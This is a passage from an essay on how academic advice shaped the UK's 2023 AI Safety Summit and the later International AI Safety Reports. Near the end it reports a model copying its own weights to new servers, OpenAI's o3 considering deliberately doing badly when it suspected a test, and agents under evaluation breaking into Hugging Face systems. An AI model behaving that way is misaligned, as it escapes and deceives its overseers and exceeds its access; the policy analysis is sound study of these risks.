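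Hall's complaint was also slightly too broad, because the prime minister still had the Council for Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers that had worked on how to use public data. But AI was only one of its many subjects, and the council didn't make up for the loss of two specialist boards within about two months.

### The missing disciplines

At McLean's hearing before the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November, the Bishop of Leeds told her that the AI Council had included an ethicist but the new AI Safety Institute did not. McLean completely agreed that this was a gap. She called AI "fundamentally a socio-technical question", meaning that it concerns how people decide to use the technology as well as how it works. She offered to suggest an ethicist to the institute and asked the bishop whether he knew a good one.

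An example shows what an ethicist might add. Suppose a model diagnoses skin cancer correctly in 95% of white patients and 85% of black patients, and the alternative is a four-month wait for a doctor. A computer scientist can measure the difference and perhaps reduce it. But whether a hospital should use the model in the meantime depends on what counts as fair and who should make that decision, and more testing does not settle either question.

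A month earlier, on 30 October, more than 100 organisations, campaigners and experts had made a broader complaint in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, published two days before the summit. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, co-ordinated the letter with two groups that campaign on data and digital rights. Academics signed it alongside unions and human rights organisations, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected, in a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, that it was a closed-door event preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules.

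The letter objected that companies had too much say in their own regulation, which is a concern about independence, and that workers and communities had too little say, which is a concern about the range of people consulted. The second objection does not depend on the first. Unions have interests of their own, since they would gain if ministers paid more attention to jobs. The case for consulting them is that they know things a machine learning professor may not, such as what happens in a warehouse when software starts setting the pace of work.

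The organisers of the AI Fringe, a series of public events, tried to fill the gap. From 30 October to 3 November, in London and elsewhere, they brought together people from civil society, industry and academia to discuss subjects beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI. Speakers could reach the public and the press, but they were not in the room with ministers.

### How narrow was the advice?

The government consulted people from a variety of fields, which critics sometimes overlooked. Its list of contributors to the GO-Science paper includes Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at Edinburgh; Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who studies how societies govern new technologies; the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh; the lawyer Marion Oswald; the economist Anton Korinek; and the political scientist Helen Margetts. Of the 31 contributors with a post at a university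 or the Turing Institute, at least these six came from the humanities, law or social sciences.

That is about a fifth, a reasonable share for a paper about what AI might be able to do, though GO-Science itself thought the paper needed more social science. The list does not show how much any of the six contributed, because it includes both people who commented on one draft and people who attended every workshop.

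The Lords inquiry heard from an even wider range of witnesses, including publishers, a copyright lawyer, consumer and equality regulators, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The National Union of Journalists, the Writers' Guild and Connected by Data, which co-organised the open letter, sent written evidence.

Some members of the closed boards also contributed in other ways. Oswald sat on the data ethics board while GO-Science was preparing its paper. Rumman Chowdhury attended that board's last meeting, on 5 September, and was working for the Taskforce by the end of October.

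Hogarth defended the Taskforce by arguing that a new team has to focus. He told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that if you try to do everything at once "you tend to do nothing". Hiring a philosopher would not speed up tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and a team that has to get results within months needs people who can run those tests.

Hall agreed with him on this, despite her criticism of the government. When Stowell asked whether the Taskforce should have a wider remit, Hall told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that this "would be the wrong thing to do". She thought the Taskforce's work on safety and national security was good but very narrow, and she wanted a separate council to cover everything else.

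Her division of labour gives specialists a role while keeping a broad range of expertise. It also makes the timing of the closures harder to defend, because a narrow Taskforce needs a broader body beside it, and the government closed two such bodies in the summer it was building up the Taskforce. GO-Science and the Lords committee consulted widely, but neither was a standing board that could return to a subject month after month.

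Lawrence said at the September hearing that the government already had other expertise. He was "a little annoyed" by Hogarth's complaint about the shortage of AI expertise in government, since he had been working with government for seven years. The Taskforce had £100 million, while UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, had a budget of around £7 billion a year. UK Research and Innovation had announced £30 million for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub a few years earlier and, more recently, £30 million more for a responsible AI programme. Lawrence was surprised by how little attention these programmes had received since language models became news.

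## How far academic advice set the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit

Nearly four weeks after the summit, Lizzie Greenhalgh, a DSIT official, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the AI Council and other experts had been "instrumental in driving the Government's response" to advanced AI, including the decision to hold the summit. Several professors had sat on the council. But one of them, Wendy Hall, who no longer received official updates, had told the same committee in October that Britain was slipping in other areas because the summit focused on a single aspect of AI.

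Both accounts could be true, since experts can persuade a government to hold a meeting without having any say in what it discusses.

### Three tests of influence

Academic advice *influenced* the agenda if the people who wrote it chose different subjects because of the advice. Nobody can observe that directly, but three tests narrow the possibilities:

- *Timing*: the advice reached the people setting the agenda before they settled it.
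- *Fit*: the agenda matches the advice on points where other people wanted something else.
- *Difference*: without the advice, the agenda would have been different.

Academic advice that arrived after the summit's agenda was settled had no influence on it. If other groups had asked for the same agenda item, it is hard to tell whose advice the government followed. If only academics asked for an item and the government included it, their advice probably made a difference, unless the government had to include that item anyway.

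### The objectives, the scope and the programme

The UK government published five objectives on 4 September 2023. It wanted the summit to produce:

- a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and why they required action
- a process for international co-operation on safety
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, such as ways to evaluate what models can do
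- a display of the good that safely developed AI could do around the world

Four of the summit's five objectives concern risk or safety, but none specifies which risks. A conference on bias in recruitment software built on a frontier model could therefore have met most of them.

Officials set a more specific scope three weeks later in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction first published on 25 September. They limited the summit to frontier AI and a few *narrow* systems, which do one kind of task but may still have dangerous abilities. They chose two kinds of risk, misuse (such as biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control. They acknowledged misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought existing international talks and national policies would deal with these better.

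The UK government then published the timetable on 16 October in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme. It listed eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on what different groups should do. The government's summaries of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), name the chairs.

| Roundtable on 1 November | Chair |
|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister |
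| Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister |
| Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
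| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, chief scientific adviser |

On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan chaired a parallel session for ministers. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described the second day to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Nine AI developers took part in Sunak's session and agreed to let governments test their next models before release.

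### Who came from universities

The government planned for about 100 participants. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford expected ministers, company heads, academics and civil society to share the places.

The final list of organisations in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries: 27 governments besides the host, 7 multilateral bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 under academia and civil society. UKTN noted in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Seventeen of the 46 were universities or parts of universities. Some universities appear more than once, so the 17 entries represent 14 institutions, half of them in North America.

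Only three of the 14 were British: Birmingham, Liverpool John Moores and Oxford, which had three entries. The list omits Cambridge, Southampton, Glasgow and York, which had employed four of the Lords committee's scientific witnesses. The government listed organisations, not people, so someone from Cambridge may have attended for the Royal Society or the Alan Turing Institute, which are both on the list.

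A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, who had talked to several of the AI pioneers attending, said they had never expected to share a podium with government leaders and were "a little bit starstruck". Attending gave scientists a chance to influence the summit's conclusions but not its agenda, because officials had published the programme two weeks earlier.

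### What arrived in time

The table lists the main sources of academic advice alongside the dates on which the government published the summit's objectives, scope and programme. It includes two parliamentary reports that drew on academic evidence.

| Advice | Date | Objectives (4 September) | Scope (25 September) | Programme (16 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' open letters | March to May | before | before | before |
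| AI Council | until July | before | before | before |
| GO-Science's consultations | April to September | mostly before | mostly before | before |
| Commons committee's interim report | end of August | days before | before | before |
| Taskforce's advisory board | named 7 September | after | before | before |
| Russell's evidence to the Lords | 19 September | after | days before | before |
| Turing Institute and British Academy events | 11 and 12 October | after | after | days before |
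| Hall's and Calder's evidence to the Lords | 17 October | after | after | after |
| GO-Science's paper; Royal Society event | 25 October | after | after | after |
| Lords committee's report | 2 February 2024 | after | after | after |

Given these dates, the Lords committee's report and the finished GO-Science paper came too late to influence the agenda. GO-Science's earlier consultations were more likely to have influenced it, because the office was also helping to organise the summit. Angela McLean told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that her part of government had spent much of the summer preparing for the summit.

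It is harder to tell whether the advisory board influenced the objectives. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced the board's members three days after the objectives came out, but Yoshua Bengio and the others must have agreed to join before the announcement and may already have been talking to officials. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, Clifford became the board's vice-chair to connect the Taskforce's work with the summit preparations. That gave Bengio direct access to one of the organisers in time to influence the summit's scope and programme.

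Advice that came after 4 September had no visible effect on the objectives. The government had promised an "iterative and consultative process", and Donelan began formal talks with other countries and companies that same week. Yet the five objectives in the October edition of the introduction match the September ones word for word, and the government arranged its account of the summit's outcomes under the same headings. Consultation could still affect the choice of topics, speakers and examples, but the government had fixed the summit's purpose before most of the consultation began.

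GO-Science's paper used what it called the government's chosen definition of frontier AI, so its experts did not set the scope of their advice. The UK government wrote in its introduction to the summit that the definition built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". The government's definition clearly resembles the one published in July by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry group. The Forum defined frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Academics may have helped develop the idea, but the government did not credit them.

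### Where the agenda fits the advice

The most useful topics for judging whose advice shaped the agenda are those on which the advisers disagreed, because a match between the agenda and an adviser's opinion means little if everyone else held the same opinion. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose it is equally likely at first that officials followed the professors or the company heads. If loss of control had a 90% chance of being on the agenda under the professors' influence and an 85% chance under the company heads', finding it there raises the probability that officials followed the professors from 50% to only 51%. A topic with chances of 60% and 20% would raise it from 50% to 75%.

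The inclusion of loss of control on the summit's agenda cannot be attributed to academic advice alone. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wanted governments to take the risk seriously, but so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the same statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

On whether to pause AI development, the summit's agenda was closer to the companies' position than to Bengio and Russell's. Bengio and Russell had also signed the open letter calling for a pause, while the three company heads had not. The programme had no session on whether to pause. It included the question of what developers should do "to scale responsibly", which presupposes that they will keep building larger models.

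In its summary of the summit's roundtable on loss of control, the UK government recorded a suggestion from the delegates that restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable while safety research continued. The government didn't attribute the suggestion to anyone, so it may have come from a professor, a minister or a campaigner.

The advisers also disagreed about present harms. GO-Science had warned that neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable future ones "would be inefficient", and Hall thought that regulating facial recognition was more urgent than dealing with generative AI. The scope paper left most such harms to others. The programme then gave them one of the four roundtables on risk, which covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. Another covered unpredictable advances, the kind of risk that GO-Science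 had said should not displace clearer ones.

The agenda was lopsided by GO-Science's standard, though less so than critics had feared. How lopsided it was depends partly on whether misuse counts as a short-term or a long-term risk. Ian Hogarth treated cyber and biological attacks as urgent problems for the security services. Clifford rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks, arguing that more powerful models would arrive within a year and that "12 months is a long time in AI".

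The roundtable on society may have been a concession. CAIDP's *UK AI Summit*, a dated list of documents and headlines, includes two headlines about the summit's narrow focus from 29 September, four days after the scope paper appeared. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that the summit would consider election disruption, and the programme came out the next day. The order of events suggests that officials listened to criticism. But unions, campaigners and peers were making the same complaint as the academics, and the government never explained why it added the topic. It left the original statement of scope on its website until the day before the summit.

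Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reports of the government excluding social harms were wrong. He regarded bias as a safety risk and said the summit had taken a fairly broad view. But he named how broadly to define "safety" as one of three big questions the summit had left open, along with open-source models and the concentration of the industry in a few countries.

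### GO-Science's sentence at Bletchley Park

Academic advice and the summit match most closely in the record of what delegates discussed. According to the summary of the roundtable on loss of control, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. This is almost exactly the sentence newspapers had quoted from the GO-Science paper a week earlier. Delegates are very unlikely to have arrived at the same wording independently, so whoever drafted the summary probably had the paper to hand.

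The summary also states that existing models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that could substantially escape human control. It therefore keeps some of the balance in GO-Science's account, which is easy to miss in a single quoted sentence.

McLean's roundtable on what scientists should do reached blunter conclusions. Its summary begins, "Current models are not the answer." The participants wanted research on new designs that would be safe from the start, off switches that nobody could remove, and tests designed by scientists. They also wanted companies to bear the burden of proving safety. Russell had asked for much the same at the Lords hearing in September. His university, Berkeley, was on the attendance list, but the summary does not attribute opinions to individuals, and other researchers shared his view.

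The participants also wanted to draw on the social sciences, hear from the public and include more languages and regions. Another lesson of the session was the need for reproducible experiments, which McLean later urged in the Lords, though the published summary describes this more generally as bringing the scientific method into risk assessment.

Schaake's group on AI in society used the word "existential" in a different sense, concluding that known frontier systems posed an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. This wording presented current harms with some of the urgency of the extinction debate, but made an already ambiguous term harder to use.

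Academic staff influenced the research delegates were shown as well as what they wrote. Emran Mian of DSIT told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that early Taskforce research had "animated" the roundtables, and Clifford said each had opened with a presentation of it. One demonstration showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people whose messages suggested that they were working class. The research director was Yarin Gal of Oxford, so a university scientist had some responsibility for the evidence shown to ministers from around the world. Mian acknowledged that much of the work had not been peer reviewed.

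### Two attempts to widen the agenda

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the best-timed attempt to broaden the subject. It had begun its inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, months before anyone announced a summit. Its first witnesses, on 25 January 2023, were the Oxford researchers Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen (Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). Osborne, who also co-founded the AI company Mind Foundry, warned MPs that technology companies might drop safeguards to keep up with competitors, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*.

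The committee published an interim report at the end of August, days before the government released its objectives. Cozier (2023) reported in *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI* that the interim report set out twelve challenges policymakers would have to meet to protect the public and keep its confidence in AI. The challenges were bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, unexplainable decisions, open-source code, copyright, liability, employment, international co-ordination and existential risk. According to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023), the committee thought the recent speed of development had made such questions less theoretical and more complex.

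The summit's programme includes bias, open-source models, international co-ordination and loss of control, but not privacy, liability or copyright, which appear only in the conclusions of the roundtable on society. The overlap is weak evidence that the report shaped the agenda, because the four shared topics were already prominent in public debate and the report came out too close to 4 September to have had much effect on the summit's objectives.

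The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not think it had succeeded in shaping the summit's agenda. *Prime Minister’s representative to AI Summit questioned on UK approach* (2023), which introduced the committee's hearing with Clifford and Mian a week after the summit, contrasted the "one major area of future risk" discussed at Bletchley Park with the committee's own twelve challenges. At the hearing, the chair, Greg Clark, pressed Mian on the use of algorithms to screen tenants and on Britain's slow progress in making such systems transparent. Tracey Crouch, another member, noted that ministers had not introduced the AI bill the committee had recommended. The government seems to have treated the committee as one of many sources of advice.

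Learned societies had a more formal role in the preparations. DSIT organised official events with the Alan Turing Institute on 11 October, the British Academy on 12 October, the trade body techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. In its introduction to the summit, the government promised that the events' results would "feed directly into the summit planning".

The Royal Society event had almost no chance of shaping the agenda, because it took place nine days after the government had published the programme and a week before delegates arrived. It was the most relevant of the four events to what scientists thought, since its subject was the safety risks of AI across the scientific disciplines. The British Academy's event took place four days before the programme was published, which left time for small changes at most.

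By the end of October the government and its partners had planned 24 events, including meetings with business leaders, investors and think tanks. According to the UK government's account of these events, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks the summit would address. They also raised deepfakes, fraud, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons. Some argued that technical fixes would not be enough without a better understanding of how people use AI, and wanted social scientists to help provide it.

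Officials warned that a view in this account might come from many participants or only one, and that they had not checked whether participants agreed. The account therefore cannot show what academics as a group recommended. It also mixes academics' opinions with those of businesses, some of which wanted Britain to gain a competitive advantage from open-source AI.

Governments did adopt one of its proposals. Officials concluded from the events that there would be "significant benefit in a synthesised assessment" of the world's evidence on AI, and on 2 November ministers from the participating countries agreed to commission a scientific report. Sunak had already proposed one on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society. Gina Neff, who directed a Cambridge centre on technology and democracy, wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) that she attended the speech, as did McLean and Ottoline Leyser,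 the head of UK Research and Innovation.

The events may have strengthened the case for the report, but the idea also had other sources. Clifford told MPs that the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for something similar. A shared understanding of the risks had been the government's first objective since September, and a report was an obvious way to pursue it.

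### Who else wanted this agenda

On 24 May 2023, two weeks before he announced the summit, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed how to develop AI safely and how to govern it. According to the Reuters report in the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats. The meeting was therefore early enough to have influenced the summit's agenda, and its subjects fit what followed.

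Hall thought the companies had considerable influence. She told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that after the release of ChatGPT, the prime minister and others at his level had looked to OpenAI and its competitors for guidance on the possible dangers. She used the term "March pivot" for the change that followed, and linked it to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the letter calling for a pause. She thought the warnings that spring contained a good deal of marketing and scaremongering.

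Her account makes it difficult to separate the scientists' influence from the companies'. Hinton and Bengio were two of the most respected researchers in the field, and a prime minister might well have listened to them even if no company had agreed. But Hinton had just left Google, and the companies' leaders were issuing similar warnings. Sunak cited both the experts' warnings and his meeting with the company heads when he announced the summit.

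When Clifford explained the decision to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he relied less on any expert's warning than on the rising cost of training models. He attributed the decision to Sunak's "observation" that powerful systems had surprised their creators and that much more powerful ones would soon follow. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. Nobody could predict what the extra spending would produce, and almost anyone would be able to use the result.

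Clifford was a technology investor and reasoned like one, but his argument also depends on research into how models improve with scale, some of it by academics. GO-Science had discussed the same uncertainty with its experts. Clifford may have left the scientists out because MPs had asked why the government held the summit, not where its ideas came from.

His own influence on the objectives is uncertain. He told MPs on 8 November that he had arrived in DSIT ten weeks earlier, around 30 August, which was less than a week before the objectives came out. He had been appointed somewhat earlier. Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* reported that he and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat, had roughly three months to bring countries and experts together. Black had a university post, as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, but he was a visiting official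 on leave from the civil service.

Hogarth, another investor, had been working on AI safety for the government since June. When he defended the Taskforce's emphasis on national security to the Communications and Digital Select Committee in September, he pointed out that the summit was only seven weeks away. The Taskforce's new director, Ollie Ilott, had come from Sunak's private office. With Hogarth reporting to Sunak and Ilott running the civil service team, Downing Street would have found it easy to make its priorities known.

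Security officials had a clear interest in the misuse roundtable. In the summit objectives it published, the government's only example of a dangerous capability was access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Professors could explain what a model was able to do, but security officials were better placed to persuade ministers that an enemy would use it.

Policy groups outside the universities had also been asking for a similar agenda. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told MPs that Britain was well placed to lead the world in understanding and managing "extreme risks from AI", which is close to the summit's purpose. The centre also recommended that the government consider more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation. Ministers were not ready to introduce this, so they either took only part of the centre's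 advice or had reached the part they agreed with independently. Mian told MPs that before the summit DSIT had relied for some technical expertise on "quite a small set of organisations", many of them small themselves.

Outside observers mostly saw the summit as Sunak's project. In the week before it, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government wrote that critics disliked the short guest list and the "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", but that Sunak had "doubled down". A week earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". After the summit, Gill again gave him most of the credit in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. Journalists and think tanks tend to attribute events to leaders, whose decisions are easy to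 see, and may miss advisers whose work is not public. But Sunak pursued the subject despite months of criticism, so he evidently cared about it himself.

### Would the agenda have been different without the academics?

The government would probably have published much the same five objectives even if GO-Science had consulted nobody and the Taskforce had appointed no professors. Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety in June, before the Taskforce had a chair. The companies, security officials and policy groups all supported a focus on severe risks, and the objectives were general enough to suit them.

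The public warnings are more likely to have mattered. If only company executives had signed the extinction statement, ministers could have suspected them of exaggerating the power of their products or trying to keep out competitors. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures made that suspicion harder to sustain. On this account, scientists influenced the agenda in the spring mostly by speaking in public, which made the danger a respectable subject for heads of government. This remains a judgement about what ministers would have found credible, because there is no way to know what would have happened without the scientists.

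Greenhalgh's tribute to the AI Council should be read with some caution. Baroness Stowell had been asking the Communications and Digital Select Committee's witnesses about suggestions that the council had failed to alert the government to recent developments. Hall had said the council wrote to a minister in 2022. Viscount Camrose and his officials wanted to show gratitude to the people whose terms they had ended, and giving them generous credit was a natural way to do so.

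Camrose also thought the council unsuitable for such a fast-moving subject because it met every quarter, so officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last. Only 89 days passed between the announcement of the summit and the publication of its objectives, enough time for about one meeting. Members could have given advice between meetings, and their earlier work may have led officials to set up the Taskforce. But by Camrose's account, the council's clearest achievement was the White Paper of March 2023, and he conceded that its tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety".

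Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT got to know Bengio through the Taskforce's advisory board, and that Bengio then agreed to chair the scientific report. Without the board, the government might have chosen someone else or found it harder to persuade him. This is good evidence that an advisory post affected one of the summit's results, but not that Bengio chose any of its topics.

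Camrose told peers that ministers had held 100 individual meetings in the run-up to the summit. He did not say how many were with academics, or whether any minister changed a plan after one. Later accounts add little on either point. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) is about the institute that grew out of the Taskforce, and no detailed scholarly study of how officials drew up the summit's agenda appears to have been published by late 2026. DSIT's drafts from June to September 2023, with readers' comments, would be much better evidence than anyone's recollections, but the government has not published them.

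## The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park

At the summit, ministers also commissioned a report on what researchers know about advanced AI and its risks. Scientists would write it, unlike the October 2023 papers, which officials had written.

A *scientific assessment* is a structured review of published evidence by a named group of experts working under written rules. The experts have to set out the evidence against their conclusions, and outsiders can check whether they followed the rules. Officials decide what goes into a government paper, even when it draws on the same experts and research. People who sign an open letter endorse a statement that somebody else has usually drafted, and nobody expects them to set out the evidence against it.

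### Who decides the wording

The UK government published the report's guiding principles in February 2024 and said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report differs from IPCC reports most in who approves the text.

The IPCC's members are governments. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They can soften or remove sentences, although the scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. The process is slow, and one country can hold up a paragraph for hours, but a government that has approved every line will find it awkward to dispute the findings later.

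Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, not the governments, makes the final decision on the AI report's scope, writers and wording. Each country nominates one member of an expert advisory panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have a dissenting view printed.

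The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate arrangement for a separate United Nations panel, in which an advisory council could amend the text by a two-thirds majority to encourage political support. The council would need the same majority to approve the final version if it could not reach consensus. If it had 33 members, as the AI report's panel did in January 2025, 22 could amend the text and 12 could block the report. Under the AI report's rules, all 33 panel members together could not change the text without the chair's agreement.

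The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, as chair. AISI hosted the secretariat, with help from Mila. The secretariat advises on the choice of writers, collates the panel's comments, co-ordinates the edits and helps make the text suitable for policymakers. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term home for the report, and AISI was still hosting it in 2026.

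Officials and companies commented on drafts of the report, and the writers accepted some of the comments. Under the rules, neither officials nor companies could insist on a change. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

Academics did most of the drafting. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), listed 28 people in the writing group, 17 of them with university posts. Two of the 17, Ben Garfinkel at Oxford and Nicole Wheeler at Birmingham, were at British universities. Only five of the 33 panel members had a university post beside their names, and many of the others were officials. The senior advisers included John McDermid, Helen Margetts, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, all of whom had advised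 the British government or Parliament in some way by the end of 2023.

Angela McLean was the first British member of the panel. According to the UK Parliament transcript of November 2023, she told peers that she was urging her counterparts in other countries to join. Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, joined. By January 2025, Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at DSIT, had replaced McLean.

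### The demand for reproducible experiments

McLean had chaired the summit's session on what scientists should do. She told the UK Parliament that one conclusion was that the study of AI risk "needs to become seriously scientific", with reproducibility at its core. She wanted properly designed experiments and properly described work. She described an experiment in another field that somebody had recently shown her, in which every treatment was different and none was repeated, so nobody could interpret the results.

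The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Suppose a tester makes one dangerous request in English and a different one in Welsh, once each, and the model refuses only the first. The cause might be the language, the request or chance, since a model can respond to the same request differently each time. Making each request 100 times in each language would separate the three.

A literature review cannot run such experiments, but its writers can decide what evidence to accept. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gave six criteria for a high-quality source, including that researchers describe their methods, admit their limitations and deal with objections. The criteria do not include McLean's standard, that someone has reproduced the result. Few people had tried to reproduce results, so a strict rule requiring this would have left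 the team with little to review.

Some striking findings still rest on very few experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described "at least one" laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers when it could. They also reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its working notes that the task might be a test and considered doing badly on purpose. Repeating tests on such a model could produce identical results without showing how it behaves in ordinary use.

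### The editions so far

The UK government published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* on 17 May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it over about six months. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, a few weeks later than planned, ahead of a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributors, including panel members from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

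Two short updates appeared that autumn. The first came out on 15 October, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025), and the second, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in November. The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it. No third edition appears to have been published by early December 2026.

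The United States has no member on the panel for the second edition. It still had one in July 2025, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce, according to the UK government's list of the panel, *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 nominating countries, one fewer than before, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a web summary of the second edition. The reason for the US absence is not public. Because the panel only advises, the absence did not delay publication, but most of the leading AI developers are American, and the report needs the US government's attention most.

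### How the wording on loss of control changed

Each edition has a section on loss of control and describes how experts disagree about it. In the first two, some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others fall in between.

| Edition | The group in between | Systems of the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A "low-likelihood" risk, worth considering because it would be so severe | No significant risk of loss of control |
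| January 2025 | A "modest-likelihood" risk, worth considering for the same reason | Cannot undermine human control, but show rudimentary forms of some of the abilities needed |
| February 2026 | No longer separate: experts find the risk either implausible or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention | "Early signs" of the abilities needed, at levels too low for loss of control |

The change from "low" to "modest" does not show that experts became more concerned, because neither edition attached a number to the words or counted the experts in each group. The experts may have changed their minds, the 96 contributors to the January 2025 edition may have held different views from the interim report's 75, or an editor may have chosen a different word. If concern did rise, it rose by more than the wording suggests. The January 2025 edition covered only the next several years, while the interim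 report set no time limit, and a danger is less likely to arrive within a few years than at any time in the future.

The 2026 wording has a different weakness, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both call the risk "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. A minister learns that many experts want work done on the problem, but can no longer tell those who expect it to happen from those who want precautions in case it does.

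Bengio also dropped a caveat. In the interim report, he noted that the 2023 statement on extinction did not explicitly refer to loss of control. Eight months later, he wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign it. Both claims are probably true, but the second attributes a motive to several hundred people who had signed a single sentence.

The January 2025 edition separated *active* loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, from *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they no longer have real oversight. The passive kind is close to the overreliance that GO-Science had described in 2023. Bengio's team wrote that researchers had studied it very little, and devoted most of the section to the active kind. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues left passive loss of control out of the section and covered similar scenarios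 partly under human autonomy.

The section became more useful in other respects. The 2026 edition lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it can do damage. Officials have little say over the first two but can influence the third, for instance by deciding whether an AI agent may open accounts, move money or run code in an electricity network.

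The framework was used again within months. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarised a study of the incident. Bengio, who co-chairs this newer panel of 40 experts, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together that summer in a real system, not a laboratory.

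The UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under the February edition's definition, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. The Hugging Face incident falls short of the February definition because people stopped the agents, but it could meet the UN's. A minister who read both documents and missed this difference might conclude that the danger had grown faster than it had. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

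### Criticisms and replies

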